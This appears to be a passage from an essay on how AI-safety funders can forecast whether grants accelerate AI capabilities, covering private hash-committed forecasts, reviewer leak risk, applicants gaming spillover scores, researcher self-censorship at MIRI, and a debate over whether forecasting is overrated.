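If a funder publicly asks whether every AI company will soon use some obscure training method, it draws those companies' attention to the method. The funder should therefore keep questions about risky projects private until the answers are known. It can still prove when it made a forecast by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that contains the forecast and some random text. Nobody can work out the forecast from the code, but anyone who later receives the file can check that it matches the code.

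Reviewers can leak ideas too. If each has a 1% chance of passing on something important, the risk with six reviewers is nearly 6%. For the few proposals where a leak would be serious, two or three trusted reviewers are better than six, even though their average forecast will be less accurate.

### Applicants who write for the score

Scientists adapt their work to what reviewers reward. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) argues that review influences which questions researchers choose to study, as well as screening out weak science. If a funder penalises spillovers, some applicants will describe a general method as a narrow one or leave out its commercial uses.

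Wu concluded that letting applicants define their own milestones would invite this kind of gaming. Funders should write the spillover questions themselves and ask reviewers what the most profitable use of the method would be, regardless of what the proposal says. Some adaptation is welcome, since funders want applicants to remove the risky parts of their projects. It would be worse if applicants responded by proposing work so useless that no company could benefit from it. Funders can guard against this by counting the safety benefit in the same calculation, because a useless project would score close to zero on both safety benefit and spillovers.

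### Researchers who become afraid to think

MIRI found that its researchers shied away from ideas when they hadn't yet worked out how those ideas might advance capabilities. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group without a deliberate decision. MIRI concluded that people should assess an idea's danger before sharing it widely, but needn't do so before mentioning it to a colleague.

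A funder can do the forecasting itself, once before the grant and again before publication if necessary. It shouldn't ask a student to estimate how many days sooner powerful AI will arrive because of a first project. Nanda's advice that newcomers should worry less fits the numbers, because an inexperienced researcher's project probably brings powerful AI forward by much less than the average of one hour. The full procedure makes sense only for large grants and for proposals that show at least two of the three signals.

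### The argument that forecasting is overrated

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money, should stop paying for forecasting. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that they have spent nearly $100 million on it and can't point to clearly better decisions as a result. The essay compares forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose fans look for problems to apply it to, and warns that forecasting feels productive because it is fun. Coefficient Giving had closed its Forecasting Fund that March, though it still supports important forecasting projects through its other funds.

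The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had influenced AI companies and government agencies, but that many of the details were confidential. A more useful reply for this purpose came from a grantmaker at Founders Pledge who is also a superforecaster. The grantmaker shared some of the scepticism and knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on 63%. But almost everyone interviewed for a recent grant saw accurate forecasts as nearly a by-product. They thought the main benefit came from the process, which made people write clear questions, state their disagreements openly and explain their reasoning in steps others could check.

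Much of the criticism in *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* concerns public platforms and tournaments, whereas a funder forecasting the effects of its own grants starts with a decision it has to make anyway. The funder might still ignore the forecasts, though. The essay says that even organisations in the effective altruism movement, which champions forecasting, ignore it when they make grants.

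In the comments, the essay's author also objected that people are really bad at estimating small percentages, so a small chance multiplied by a big number isn't worth much. That objection applies directly to the worked example. If k is 1, open funding is slightly better than staged publication when the 60-day outcome has a 1% chance, and staged publication is better above about 1.3%. No reviewer can tell 1% from 1.3%, but the two choices are almost equally good at that point, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. Declining the project would be better than funding it openly only if the chance were above 7%, and reviewers can reasonably say whether they believe that. The funder should work out where its decision would change before it argues about the exact probability.

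A funder could test whether these forecasts are worth the trouble by following Wu's suggestion for government agencies. It would collect the forecasts alongside its usual reviews, make its decisions as usual, and then work out which grants it would have made using the forecasts. If the two sets of grants were nearly identical after 50 proposals, it could stop collecting forecasts.
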